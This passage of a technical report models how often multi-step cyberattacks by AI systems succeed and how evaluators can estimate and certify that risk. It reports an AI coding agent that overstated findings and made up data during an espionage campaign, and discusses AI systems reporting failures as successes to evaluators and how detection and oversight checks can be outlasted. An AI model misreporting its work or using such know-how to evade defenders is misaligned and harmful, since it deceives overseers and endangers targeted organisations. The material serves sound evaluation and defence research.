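With d = 0.1, the third step of the running example eventually succeeds 94% of the time. Multiplying the corresponding figures for all five steps gives a success rate of 0.87 for the whole chain, which drops to 0.53 with d = 0.5. If defenders caught every failure, the chain's success rate would be 0.31, the same as for a single attempt.

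An attacker who kept failing would make 1/d failed tries on average before being caught, so d = 0.1 limits the attacker much as a cap of ten failures would. This hardly affects steps that usually work, but it severely limits difficult ones. A step with a 1% chance of success per try eventually succeeds only 9% of the time if d is 0.1, compared with 50% if d is 0.01.

Permanent obstacles make detection more effective, because an attacker facing an impossible target will eventually be caught. If the third step is impossible on 20% of targets, the whole-chain success rate at d = 0.1 falls from 0.87 to 0.72.

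The formula covers only detection after a failed try, but a successful try can also leave traces. If defenders are as likely to catch a successful try as a failed one at each of the first four steps, the whole-chain rate falls from 0.87 to 0.57 at d = 0.1 and from 0.53 to 0.03 at d = 0.5. Greater skill protects an attacker from being detected through failures but not through successes, since even a perfect attacker has to pass all five steps. Before using a measured detection rate, an analyst therefore needs to know whether it covers failed tries, successful ones or both.

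### The chain of states, and when to simulate

This model is an *absorbing Markov chain*. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, and an absorbing state is one that the process never leaves. The running example has five ordinary states, for zero to four completed steps, and two absorbing ones, "goal reached" and "caught". From each ordinary state, the attacker moves forward with probability p, moves to "caught" with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise stays in the same state.

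To solve the chain, the analyst writes one equation for each ordinary state. The equation sets the chance of eventually reaching the goal from that state equal to the average of the chances from the possible next states, weighted by the probability of moving to each. In the running example, solving these equations gives the same answer as multiplying the five eventual success rates. The method also works when the answer is not a simple product, such as when a failure sends the attacker back two steps.

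Detection can also set an attack back without ending it. In Outkin and colleagues' model, defenders who detect an intrusion push the attacker back, and the contest has no fixed end. An attacker with unlimited time will usually get through, so the chance of eventual success is not very informative. Outkin and colleagues calculate how long success takes and what share of the time the attacker holds a completed attack, ready to use. In the running example with d = 0.5, an attacker who can start again after each detection needs 1.9 campaigns on average to succeed.

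A constant detection rate is unrealistic if defenders learn from what they see. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) models the chance of stopping the next move as rising with the number of moves the defenders have already observed. Suppose a step succeeds in 10% of tries, and defenders have a 10% chance of catching the first failure, a 20% chance of catching the second, and so on. The step eventually succeeds 31% of the time, compared with 53% if the detection rate stayed at 10%.

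Valizadeh and van Dijk find that an attacker's chance of finishing a long attack depends on how fast the defenders learn. If the defenders' chance of stopping the next move levels off below certainty, the time the attacker needs grows only as a power of the number of steps, so a patient attacker can finish. If that chance approaches certainty fast enough, the attacker's chance of finishing within a given time shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of steps.

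In a Markov chain, the next move can depend only on the current state, so an analyst who wants to include learning must add the number of observed moves to the state. Five stages and up to ten observed moves make about fifty states, and a computer can solve a chain of that size instantly. Each further detail, such as the remaining budget, the time since the last alarm or what the attacker has learned about the target, multiplies the number of states.

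When an attack is complicated enough, it is easier to simulate it thousands of times with random outcomes and count the successes. Outkin and colleagues say that a Markov chain may be less precise than a simulation when the attack has a complicated structure or when either side's decisions depend on a long history. Simulation also suits attacks in which several attempts run at once and affect each other. Like testing by full runs, it works poorly when success is very rare.

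With either method, the analyst still has to run the model separately for each kind of target or attacker and average the results.

### Compute budget as a source of retries

An AI system with a larger token budget can make more attempts, longer ones or both. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this helps up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. On 71 self-contained cyber tasks, the success rates of all ten models tested were still rising at the 50-million-token limit. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently at the limit of its abilities, and Claude Mythos Preview had done so after completing most of the steps.

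A low score on a small token budget can therefore mean that the system ran out of tokens before finishing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, always solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

Extra tokens are not equivalent to independent tries, however. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is enough for 25 of the smaller runs, and if those runs were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time.

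McFadyen and colleagues found direct evidence that models repeat themselves. They let each model submit up to 999 answers per run, but ended the run if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, 31% of runs ended this way, even though the evaluators told the model that each answer was wrong. Only 0.3% ended because the model ran out of tokens. The useful number of tries for these models was therefore much smaller than the number their token budget allowed.

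Feedback made retries more useful on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, retries raised success by 25 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was right, compared with 9 points when they weren't. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, the difference was small and not statistically significant. An attacker can often see whether a step has worked, so tests without this feedback may underestimate the value of retries in an attack.

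Evaluators can also split a budget among several runs. Splitting it among ten runs raised average success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only 3 to 6 points on the three benchmarks where models, like attackers, work in an environment that keeps its state. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath. McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison on cyber tasks.

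A fresh run acts as a full reset because the model loses all its earlier work, while a longer run keeps that work along with any errors the model fails to notice and repair.

METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a real incident had shared their discoveries, so that parallel attempts pooled their progress. In the example of four steps that each succeed once in 1,000 tries, suppose ten agents make 100 tries each under full retention. If they work separately, the chance that any of them completes the attack is about 0.004%. If every agent can build on steps the others have completed, they are in effect making 1,000 tries at a single attack, and the chance is 1.9%, roughly 500 times as high.

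## Noticing and repairing errors, with and without human help

The retry calculations assumed that the attacker always knows when a step has failed. In the running example, three tries at each step raise the whole-chain success rate from 0.31 to 0.92. If the attacker notices only half of all failures, and an unnoticed failure ruins the attempt, the rate rises only to 0.53.

### The recovery formula

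*Recovery* means noticing an error and repairing it before it ends the attempt. A retry repeats the step, but a repair can fix just the part that went wrong or use a different method, so it may be more or less likely to work than the first try. If p is the chance of getting the step right at first, v the chance of noticing a failure and r the chance of repairing a failure once someone has noticed it, then:

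effective step success = p + (1 − p) × v × r

If the attacker repairs half of all failures, v × r is 0.5. The step rates in the running example become 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the whole-chain rate rises from 0.31 to 0.58. Longer chains gain more. For example, the whole-chain rate for thirty steps at 0.90 each rises about fivefold. In Ord's constant-hazard model, repairing half of all errors halves the hazard, which doubles the length of task that a system completes half the time.

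Because v and r multiply, a low value of either limits recovery. An attacker who notices 90% of failures but can repair only 10% of those recovers from 9% of all failures. Noticing every failure would raise that to 10%, while repairing half of the noticed failures would raise it to 45%.

Analysts can easily count error recovery twice. In most tests of AI agents, the system sees the results of its actions and can fix mistakes during the run, so the step score already includes those repairs. The formula is useful for accounting for help that the test left out, such as a person or a second AI system checking the work.

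### Failures reported as success

Suppose an AI system never repairs its failures but reports half of them as successes. In the running example, its reported step rates are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.58, but the attack succeeds only 31% of the time. An evaluator who trusted the reports could not tell this system from one that repairs half its failures. Evaluators therefore have to score steps by checking the state of the target.

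Attackers have the same problem with false reports. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company doesn't say how often the reports were false, so this case doesn't provide a value for v.

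An unnoticed failure passes a hidden defect to later steps. Suppose two systems each have a whole-chain success rate of 0.58. The first notices every failure but can repair only half, so 58% of its attempts appear to finish, and all of those are real successes. The second notices only half its failures but repairs all of those, so every attempt appears to finish, but 42% contain a defect. An attacker using the second system wastes effort on attempts that have already failed and may not learn that they failed.

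An attacker can still discover a hidden defect when later work that relies on it fails. The attacker then has to work out which earlier step caused the defect and redo whatever depended on it, so a late repair usually takes more work than an early one. Tests from prepared states leave out this problem because evaluators make sure that the earlier steps are sound. Evaluators could plant a defect in some of the prepared states and count how often the system finds it.

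### How much a checker catches

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how often one person catches another's mistakes. Their field, *human reliability analysis*, estimates the chance of human error in safety-critical work. One of its most widely used methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

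In THERP, failure at one task makes failure at the next more likely. For checking, the first task is the original work and the second is the check. N is the share of errors the checker would miss when working independently. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces THERP's formulas for its five levels of dependence. The table applies them with N = 20%. Its last column assumes that the checker reviews every step of the running example and that the attacker can repair every error the checker finds.

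| Dependence | Share of errors missed | With N = 0.2 | Whole-chain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 0.81 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 24% | 0.78 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 31% | 0.72 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 60% | 0.52 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.31 |

The formula for high dependence describes a checker who accepts the mistake automatically half the time and checks independently the other half. Making this checker more careful helps little. Cutting N, the chance of missing an error when checking independently, from 20% to 2% lowers the share of missed errors only from 60% to 51%. Making the original checker fully independent lowers it to 20%.

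According to Yang and Park, the handbook's dependence values had no documented basis, and the handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. They measured dependence as the weight on automatic failure, which is 50% in the formula for high dependence. Across eight pairs of actions, this weight ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate came from only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the pairs were successive actions rather than a piece of work and a check on it. Dependence tended to be higher when both actions were of the same type or used the same part of the display.

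Requiring a second person to check work doesn't guarantee that the check is independent. The consultancy Human Reliability cites a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues in which staff followed a double-checking policy more than 90% of the time, but the two checks were independent in only 1% of cases. If the first person tells the second what to expect, the second tends to confirm it.

When an AI model reviews its own work, the dependence between making an error and failing to catch it is probably closer to high than to zero. The model still has the blind spots that caused the error, and if it reviews the work in the same session, it also rereads the reasoning that led to the mistake. A fresh session removes that reasoning but not the blind spots, while a different model may have different ones. The target itself is often the most independent check, since trying a password shows whether it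 works. But some errors, such as setting off a silent alarm, give the attacker no such signal.

THERP's figure of 60% describes people, so evaluators would have to measure it separately for AI. They could show a model some of its own mistakes alongside equally subtle mistakes from other sources, without telling it which were its own. If it missed 60% of its own mistakes and 20% of the others, the result would match what THERP calls high dependence. Reactor-simulator studies for the NRC already count failed recoveries separately for self-checking and for checking by colleagues.

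### What human help adds

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024), an early cyber benchmark, tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o with and without human help on 33 tasks, each with a vulnerable system to break into. The agent completed 21% of the tasks alone and 64% with a person's help. On the 11 tasks based on real-world vulnerabilities, help raised the rate from 9% to 73%.

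In the assisted version, a person gave the agent one sub-task at a time. The agent worked on it alone and then wrote a report, which the person used to choose the next sub-task. The person could also point out a mistake and tell the agent to correct it. Assuming the agent also completed with help the seven tasks it had completed alone, human help rescued 14 of the 26 tasks it had failed alone, a recovery rate of 54%.

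Noticing errors accounts for only part of that gain, because the person also planned the work and the software cleared the agent's memory after each sub-task, keeping only the report. Gioacchini and colleagues think clearing the memory helped the agent focus, but they did not test its effect separately. Even with help, the agent failed 12 tasks, and on some of them it kept using an approach that did not suit the target. These success rates are now out of date, since later models complete much longer simulated attacks without human help.

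The espionage campaign shows that an attack may need little human time. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made a few other decisions, such as whether to move from gathering information to active intrusion, whether to use stolen login details and which data to take. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of AI work.

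The AI's share of the work doesn't show how much the attack's success depended on human review. The attack may have depended on the brief reviews if they caught false reports that would otherwise have ruined the intrusions, but if the reviewers mostly approved what the AI proposed, it might have succeeded almost as often without them. Anthropic describes where people made decisions but doesn't say how often they changed the plan.

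Recent systems still need help on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If, for example, 80% of such tasks succeeded, fewer than 40% would have succeeded with no intervention, though some of the others might have succeeded without the help they received. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and estimated how long each task would take a person. The tasks were research work at OpenAI, where the people intervening knew the field well, and many attackers would be less able to help.

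Repairing a single failure can make a large difference. In the running example, 31% of attempts would have no failures and another 43% would have exactly one. An attacker who could always repair one failure per attempt would complete the chain 74% of the time. If the repair worked only half the time, the figure would be 53%.

### Correcting errors by voting

AI systems can also correct errors without human help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that got 99.9% of moves right would have essentially no chance of finishing without a mistake.

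MAKER used a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system kept asking for answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, its answers are independent and all its wrong answers agree (the worst case), then:

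P(correct answer wins) = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99% and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

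The formula requires errors to be independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both. At an error rate of around 1 in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, and under THERP's high dependence level about five of them would have been shared. Low dependence would have produced an average of only about 0.5 shared errors, so the test could easily have missed it.

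In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially when the researchers counted very long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers removed many of the shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds to settle.

Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to win, whether right or wrong. In the running example, voting until one answer leads by three votes would raise the third step's success rate from 0.6 to 0.77 and the whole chain's from 0.31 to 0.75. But if the third step's rate were 0.4 and the wrong answers agreed, voting would lower it to 0.23. If just one of the puzzle's million moves were like this, the chance of solving the puzzle would be at most 23%. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make the whole process fail.

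The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to choose one. Every move was small, about equally hard, and depended only on a position that fits in a few lines. Each move also had one correct answer, and the system could compare answers exactly. In an attack, a step may involve choosing between several reasonable plans with incomplete information about the target. Trying an action can also alert defenders, so an AI system would have to vote on proposals before acting. Voting might make routine parts of an attack more reliable, but the experiment gives little reason to expect the same gain on stages that require judgement.

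Splitting the work into isolated steps also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same puzzle and a second one, explains that discarding the history at each step stops earlier errors in the model's context from causing more errors. But a model that sees only the current position is less likely to notice that an earlier step went wrong.

### Knowing when to override

An analyst may be tempted to estimate how often a person and an AI system succeed together by using the better of their two rates at each step. Suppose the attacker has the usual rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the AI system has rates of 0.6, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. Alone, the attacker completes the chain 31% of the time and the AI system 23%. Using the better rate at each step gives an estimate of 52% for the two together.

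The attacker could succeed 52% of the time by giving the AI system the three middle steps, if the handoffs caused no errors. But the attacker would have to know who is better at each step. An attacker who assigned each step at random would succeed 28% of the time, less often than by working alone.

Attackers may instead let the AI system try every step and override it when its work looks wrong. At the third step, the system succeeds 80% of the time and the attacker 60%. If the attacker notices half of the system's errors and redoes the step each time, still with a 60% chance of success, the success rate rises by 6 percentage points. But the attacker will also override some correct work, and 40% of those overrides will turn a success into a failure. The combined success rate is about 83% if the attacker overrides 10% of the correct results, and it falls below the system's 80% if the attacker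 overrides more than about 19% of them.

A team can also succeed more often than the better of the two rates. If the attacker and the AI system fail independently at this step, at least one of them gets it right 92% of the time, so an attacker who always knew which one to trust would succeed at that rate. Separate scores for the person and the AI system aren't enough to predict where in this range a team will fall, because neither score measures how well the person spots the system's mistakes.

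Recognizing when AI help is wrong usually takes expertise, so the people who most need help with a step are often the least able to spot its errors. If a novice learned the step from the same AI system, their checking would also depend heavily on what that system taught them.

### What autonomous scores leave out

A score from a fully autonomous test estimates how often an attack succeeds when nobody supervises the AI system. In the running example, a skilled operator who repaired half of the system's failures would almost double that rate. A low autonomous score is therefore weak evidence that a supervised attack would fail, unless the system gets stuck at a step that the operator can't do either. A high score can't understate supervised success by much, since human help can add at most five percentage points to an autonomous rate of 95%.

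Evaluators could measure the effect of human help by continuing some runs after they fail. They would first record whether the AI system had noticed the failure, which gives an estimate of v for the system working alone. They could then ask a person to find and fix the problem within a set time, and let the run continue. Repeating this with novices and experts would show how much the result depends on the operator's expertise. They would also need to publish the unaided success rate, because an assisted rate alone doesn't show how much the person contributed.

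## Estimating whole-chain success from milestone tests

When an AI system has never completed a whole attack in testing, evaluators can still estimate its chance of doing so by testing it on milestones. The estimate depends on the state each test starts from and on whether an attacker has to pass every milestone. If the system fails every test, evaluators can calculate how many tries an attacker could make before the risk exceeds a chosen limit.

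### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided a task into ordered milestones, ran the AI system several times from a prepared state at the start of each one, and multiplied the milestones' success rates.

A few runs per milestone leave a lot of uncertainty, so Phuong and colleagues also calculated a Bayesian upper bound on the success rate for the whole task. A Bayesian calculation starts with a *prior*, the plausibility assigned to each possible success rate before any testing, and updates it with the results. They gave each milestone a uniform prior, in which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After s successes in n runs, the milestone's expected success rate is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The whole-task rate has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding the upper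 bound.

One of their tasks had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every one. The expected success rate at each milestone is therefore 1 in 12, and the product is about 1 in 20,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report an upper bound on the product of below 1 in 2,700. Multiplying the four milestones' upper bounds of 28% would give about 1 in 150, but that is too cautious because the four rates are unlikely to all be at the top of their ranges.

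With few runs, the prior has a large effect. If evaluators ran each step of the running example ten times and saw 9, 8, 6, 8 and 9 successes, the expected whole-chain rate would be 0.23 instead of 0.31, because a uniform prior pulls each rate towards one half. With 100 runs per step and the same success rates, it would be 0.30.

The estimate also depends on the number of milestones. Forty failures spread over eight milestones instead of four would lower the expected success rate from 1 in 20,700 to 1 in 5.8 million. That drop is reasonable only if attackers must pass all eight. It also assumes the eight rates are independent, which ignores the possibility that the tests understate the system's ability at all of them.

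### Why separate estimates vary less

Højmark and colleagues prove that N runs at each milestone give an estimate that varies no more than one from N full runs, provided the milestones capture the whole task. If P is the whole-chain rate, the variances are:

full runs: P² × (1/P − 1) ÷ N

milestones: approximately P² × [(1/p₁ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)] ÷ N

In the running example, the typical error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 full runs and 3.7 with 100 runs at each milestone. But the milestone tests take 500 tries at single steps, while the full runs take only about 340 because many end early. With 340 tries spread evenly over the milestones, the typical error would be 4.4 points, hardly better than with full runs.

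The advantage is much larger when success is rare. Suppose a system passes each of a task's four milestones 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 10,000 runs. Of 100 full runs, about ten pass the first milestone and one passes the second, which leaves almost no evidence about the last two. The typical error in the estimated whole-task success rate is ten times the true rate. With 100 separate runs at each milestone, the error is about two-thirds of the true rate, compared with five times the true rate if all 400 tries were full runs.

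### A test against full runs

Højmark and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate on ten tasks involving code, files, logic and maths, each with two to eight milestones. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which favours the milestone method. For each task they made 100 full runs and 100 runs per milestone, using GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5. Each run at a later milestone continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, so the starting states came from the model rather than a human-written solution.

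They scored the full runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under the other rule, only the final answer counted. The table gives five of the ten tasks:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper bound | Full runs, milestones in order | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following clues through files | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
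| Calculating gas volumes | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Analysing sales data | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci calculations | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| Modifying a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

Under the strict rule, the measured rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. The exception was the program-modifying task, where the measured rate of 1% comes from a single success in 100 runs. A true rate of 0.3% would still give a 26% chance of at least one success in that many runs, so this result is weak evidence against the method.

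When only the final answer counted, the milestone estimate was too low on every task, and on seven of the ten the measured rate was above the interval. Chance could explain two of those seven misses in a sample of 100 runs (25% against an upper bound of 23%, and 76% against 75%), but not gaps of 35 to 40 percentage points, such as those for the clue and gas-volume tasks.

### Successes by other routes

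The estimates were too low because the milestone method counts only one route to the goal. In the clue task, 79 of 100 runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 had also submitted the right answer at every milestone in order. The other 33 succeeded by a different route. A system may take the milestones in a different order, skip one, guess an intermediate result or correct a mistake later. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a large program with several bugs, where more than one of them could sensibly be fixed first. They expect a predefined list of milestones to miss more possible routes as tasks become more complex.

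The whole-chain rate is the sum of two parts:

P(success) = P(success through every milestone in order) + P(success by another route)

Even perfect estimates of the milestone rates give only the chance that an attempt succeeds by passing every milestone. In the running example, if half the attempts that fail at the third step found another way to reach the fourth, the whole-chain rate would rise from 0.31 to 0.41. Running the third milestone's test more often would not reveal this difference.

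An attacker cares only about reaching the goal, so scoring by the final result is closer to the risk an analyst wants to estimate. Evaluators can reduce the bias in milestone scores by defining milestones as states every attacker has to reach, such as control of a particular machine, rather than as methods of getting there. They can also check whether successful full runs skipped any milestones.

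### Pricing an expert's help

If a system never passes a milestone, multiplying its observed success rates gives zero. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues used a fallback called *expert best-of-N*. At each decision, the system generates N candidate actions, which are ranked by how probable the model considers them. A human expert picks the first one that looks likely to make progress. The evaluators then charge for the help. Picking the candidate in position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, and each bit halves the estimated success rate, so:

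P(success) ≈ the product of 1 ÷ (i(i + 1)) over all decisions

Picking the top candidate takes 1 bit and multiplies the estimate by 1/2. Picking the second takes about 2.6 bits and multiplies it by 1/6. These factors act as a prior over which candidate the expert will need. They get smaller further down the list and add up to 1 over all possible positions.

Even choosing the top candidate halves the estimate, so a system that makes ten decisions and gets every one right without help would receive an estimate of 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues tried the method on their ten tasks, with 16 candidates per decision and three guided runs per task, and it underestimated the success rate on all of them. On the simplest task, repeatedly doubling a number, the model succeeded 96% of the time alone, but the method gave an estimate of 0.4%, about what eight top choices would produce. On the gas-volume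 task, the model found the right answer 91% of the time, but the estimate was 0.2%. Højmark and colleagues left out guided runs that failed, which can only have raised these estimates.

They trace the error to a faulty version of *importance sampling*, a technique that makes a rare event happen more often and then uses a weight to correct the estimate. The correct weight for an action is the probability that the model would take it unaided, divided by the action's probability under the expert's guidance. If almost every candidate action would make progress, the weight should be close to 1, but the faulty version never uses a weight above 1/2.

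Changing how much each bit lowers the estimated success rate would not solve this. Adding ten trivial decisions to an easy task adds at least ten bits but barely changes the success rate, so an easy task and a hard one can have the same number of bits, and no formula can turn that number into the right success rate for both. The method is still useful because it needs no milestones and can bring out behaviour that a system rarely shows on its own. The number of bits can serve as a rough record of how much help the system needed, but not as a probability.

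### Starting from states the system reached

Engineers and physicists also estimate the probability of rare events by multiplying the success rates of stages, but they start later stages from states reached in earlier ones. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) traces one such method, *multilevel splitting*, to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particles passing through nuclear shielding. Most simulated particles stop early, so the method copies those that get furthest and follows the copies. In the simplest version, which *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes, the simulation saves its complete state whenever a run completes a stage, and later runs start from the saved states.

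Au and Beck proposed *subset simulation* in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). It likewise expresses a small failure probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities. At each stage, it generates more cases by randomly changing those that have already reached it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation to estimate how often language models produce rare outputs.

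Højmark and colleagues' version of the milestone method resembles splitting, because later runs start from whatever state the earlier ones left. Tests that start from a state prepared by a person can miss the effects of earlier mistakes. Suppose half the attempts that reach a step have no hidden mistakes and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half have hidden mistakes and succeed 50% of the time. The success rate among attempts that reach the step is 70%, but tests from a prepared state without mistakes would give 90%.

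Software tasks show that inherited mistakes can matter this much. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five AI models attempt tasks either from a clean start or from work that another model had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. The models were not warned that anything was wrong. When they started from the inherited work, their success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower on one benchmark and 21 to 35 points lower on another. On the first benchmark, 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the model, ended with the same tests failing as at the start. Milestone states differ from this inherited work because they have passed a check. But a check can miss defects, and the median inherited state on the first benchmark already passed 98% of the hidden tests.

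Evaluators can avoid prepared states by recording which milestones a system passes during full runs. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, did this for security tasks, including one that required an agent to find a piece of information and use it later. Many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs failed before finding the information, but most of those that found it finished the task. A hint about the early obstacle raised the share that found it to 95%, compared with 66% with an uninformative message. The same hint had the opposite effect on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose failures came more often after that point. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a bottleneck found in one model will limit the next.

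Success rates from full runs are the conditional probabilities that the chain rule multiplies, but few runs reach the late milestones. Splitting gets more runs to those milestones, but it has a similar weakness when success is very rare. If only three runs pass the first milestone, every later run descends from one of those three, so their peculiarities affect the whole estimate. If none passes, splitting can't start. Phuong and colleagues used human-prepared states to test all four milestones, even though the models never got past the first.

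Højmark and colleagues recommended looking at *weighted ensemble sampling*, which keeps runs that have not followed the expected route. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses them after an hour. Ten have passed the first milestone. The evaluator continues 50 runs copied from those ten, each with a weight of 0.002, and 50 runs drawn from the other 90, each with a weight of 0.018. The two groups still represent 10% and 90% of the probability, but half the effort now goes to the runs that are ahead. The evaluator repeats this several times, then adds up the weights of all the runs that reached the goal, including any that skipped a milestone.

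*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to rare outputs such as toxic stories. The paper proves that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the runs, so a poor choice of milestones only makes it less precise. Copying a partly written text is easy, but copying an attack in progress would also require copying the state of every machine in the simulated network. The method also still needs some runs to succeed.

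### What forty failures certify

Phuong and colleagues' bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to one run through the whole task, but an attacker can try again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same forty failures to calculate how many tries an attacker could make while the risk of completing all four milestones stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. That confidence level means that if a system's risk is above 1%, the procedure would wrongly certify it at most 2.5% of the time. Phuong and colleagues' bound is Bayesian and gives no such guarantee, so the two results are not directly comparable.

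The calculation starts with every set of milestone success rates that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time. For a single run through the task, the worst of these sets has a success rate of 8.8% at each of the four milestones, which gives a whole-chain rate of 8.8%⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Forty failed runs of the whole task would show only that the whole-chain rate is below 8.8%.

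The number of tries the record covers then depends on how much progress a failure erases. Counting each attempt at a single milestone as one try, the record covers 185 tries if a failure erases all progress (full reset) and 10 if it erases none (full retention). At the same success rates of 8.8%, an attacker who had 185 tries and kept all progress would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. An evaluator who wrongly assumed full reset could therefore certify the risk as below 1% when the attack is almost certain to succeed.

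More testing also helps far more under full reset. The full-reset figures below come from a simpler formula that gives slightly lower numbers, 169 instead of 185 for ten failures per milestone:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Tries covered, full reset | Tries covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests covers about 15 times as many tries under full reset, but only about twice as many under full retention. To cover a million tries at a risk of 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures in total under full reset and 16 million under full retention. No evaluator could run 16 million tests, so evaluators can't use milestone tests to certify a risk that low for a persistent attacker who keeps all progress.

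If there are checkpoints, testing every milestone equally can waste runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when the target risk is very low, nearly all tests should be split equally among the milestones in stretches that an attacker would rarely complete within the available tries. Evaluators must fix the number of tests in advance, and the procedure certifies nothing if the model succeeds even once, so it is of little use for models that already pass some milestones.

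### The transport assumption

All these figures assume that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those in a real attack. This transport assumption is untested, and it has to hold after every possible history of the attack, including what the system remembers, what it has learned about the target and any advice from a person. The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't skip milestones or take another route, but many runs in Højmark and colleagues' experiment succeeded in one of these ways.

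A shared cause can break the assumption even when the average success rates are low. Suppose 5% of targets have a flaw that makes every try succeed, and every try fails on the rest. If evaluators test each milestone on fresh targets, each test has a 5% chance of success, and there is a 13% chance that all forty fail. Evaluators would then certify a risk below 1% for up to 185 tries under full reset, but an attacker would succeed on 5% of targets with four tries. Although the average rate at each milestone is below 8.8%, as certified, the certificate understates the risk of the whole attack because the remaining tries are certain to succeed once the first one has.

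Testing on a single target makes this worse. If evaluators ran all forty tests on one randomly chosen target, they would see forty failures 95% of the time. Using a different target for each run makes them more likely to notice the flaw, although it doesn't make the steps independent.

Learning can also violate the assumption. A system might succeed at a milestone 1% of the time when it starts from a prepared state, but 20% of the time after learning from several failures how the target responds. Tests that clear its memory before each run would measure only the 1%. Inherited mistakes instead make real attempts harder than the tests, which a certificate allows for. But an average drop in success, like the one Li and colleagues measured, doesn't show that success falls after every history.

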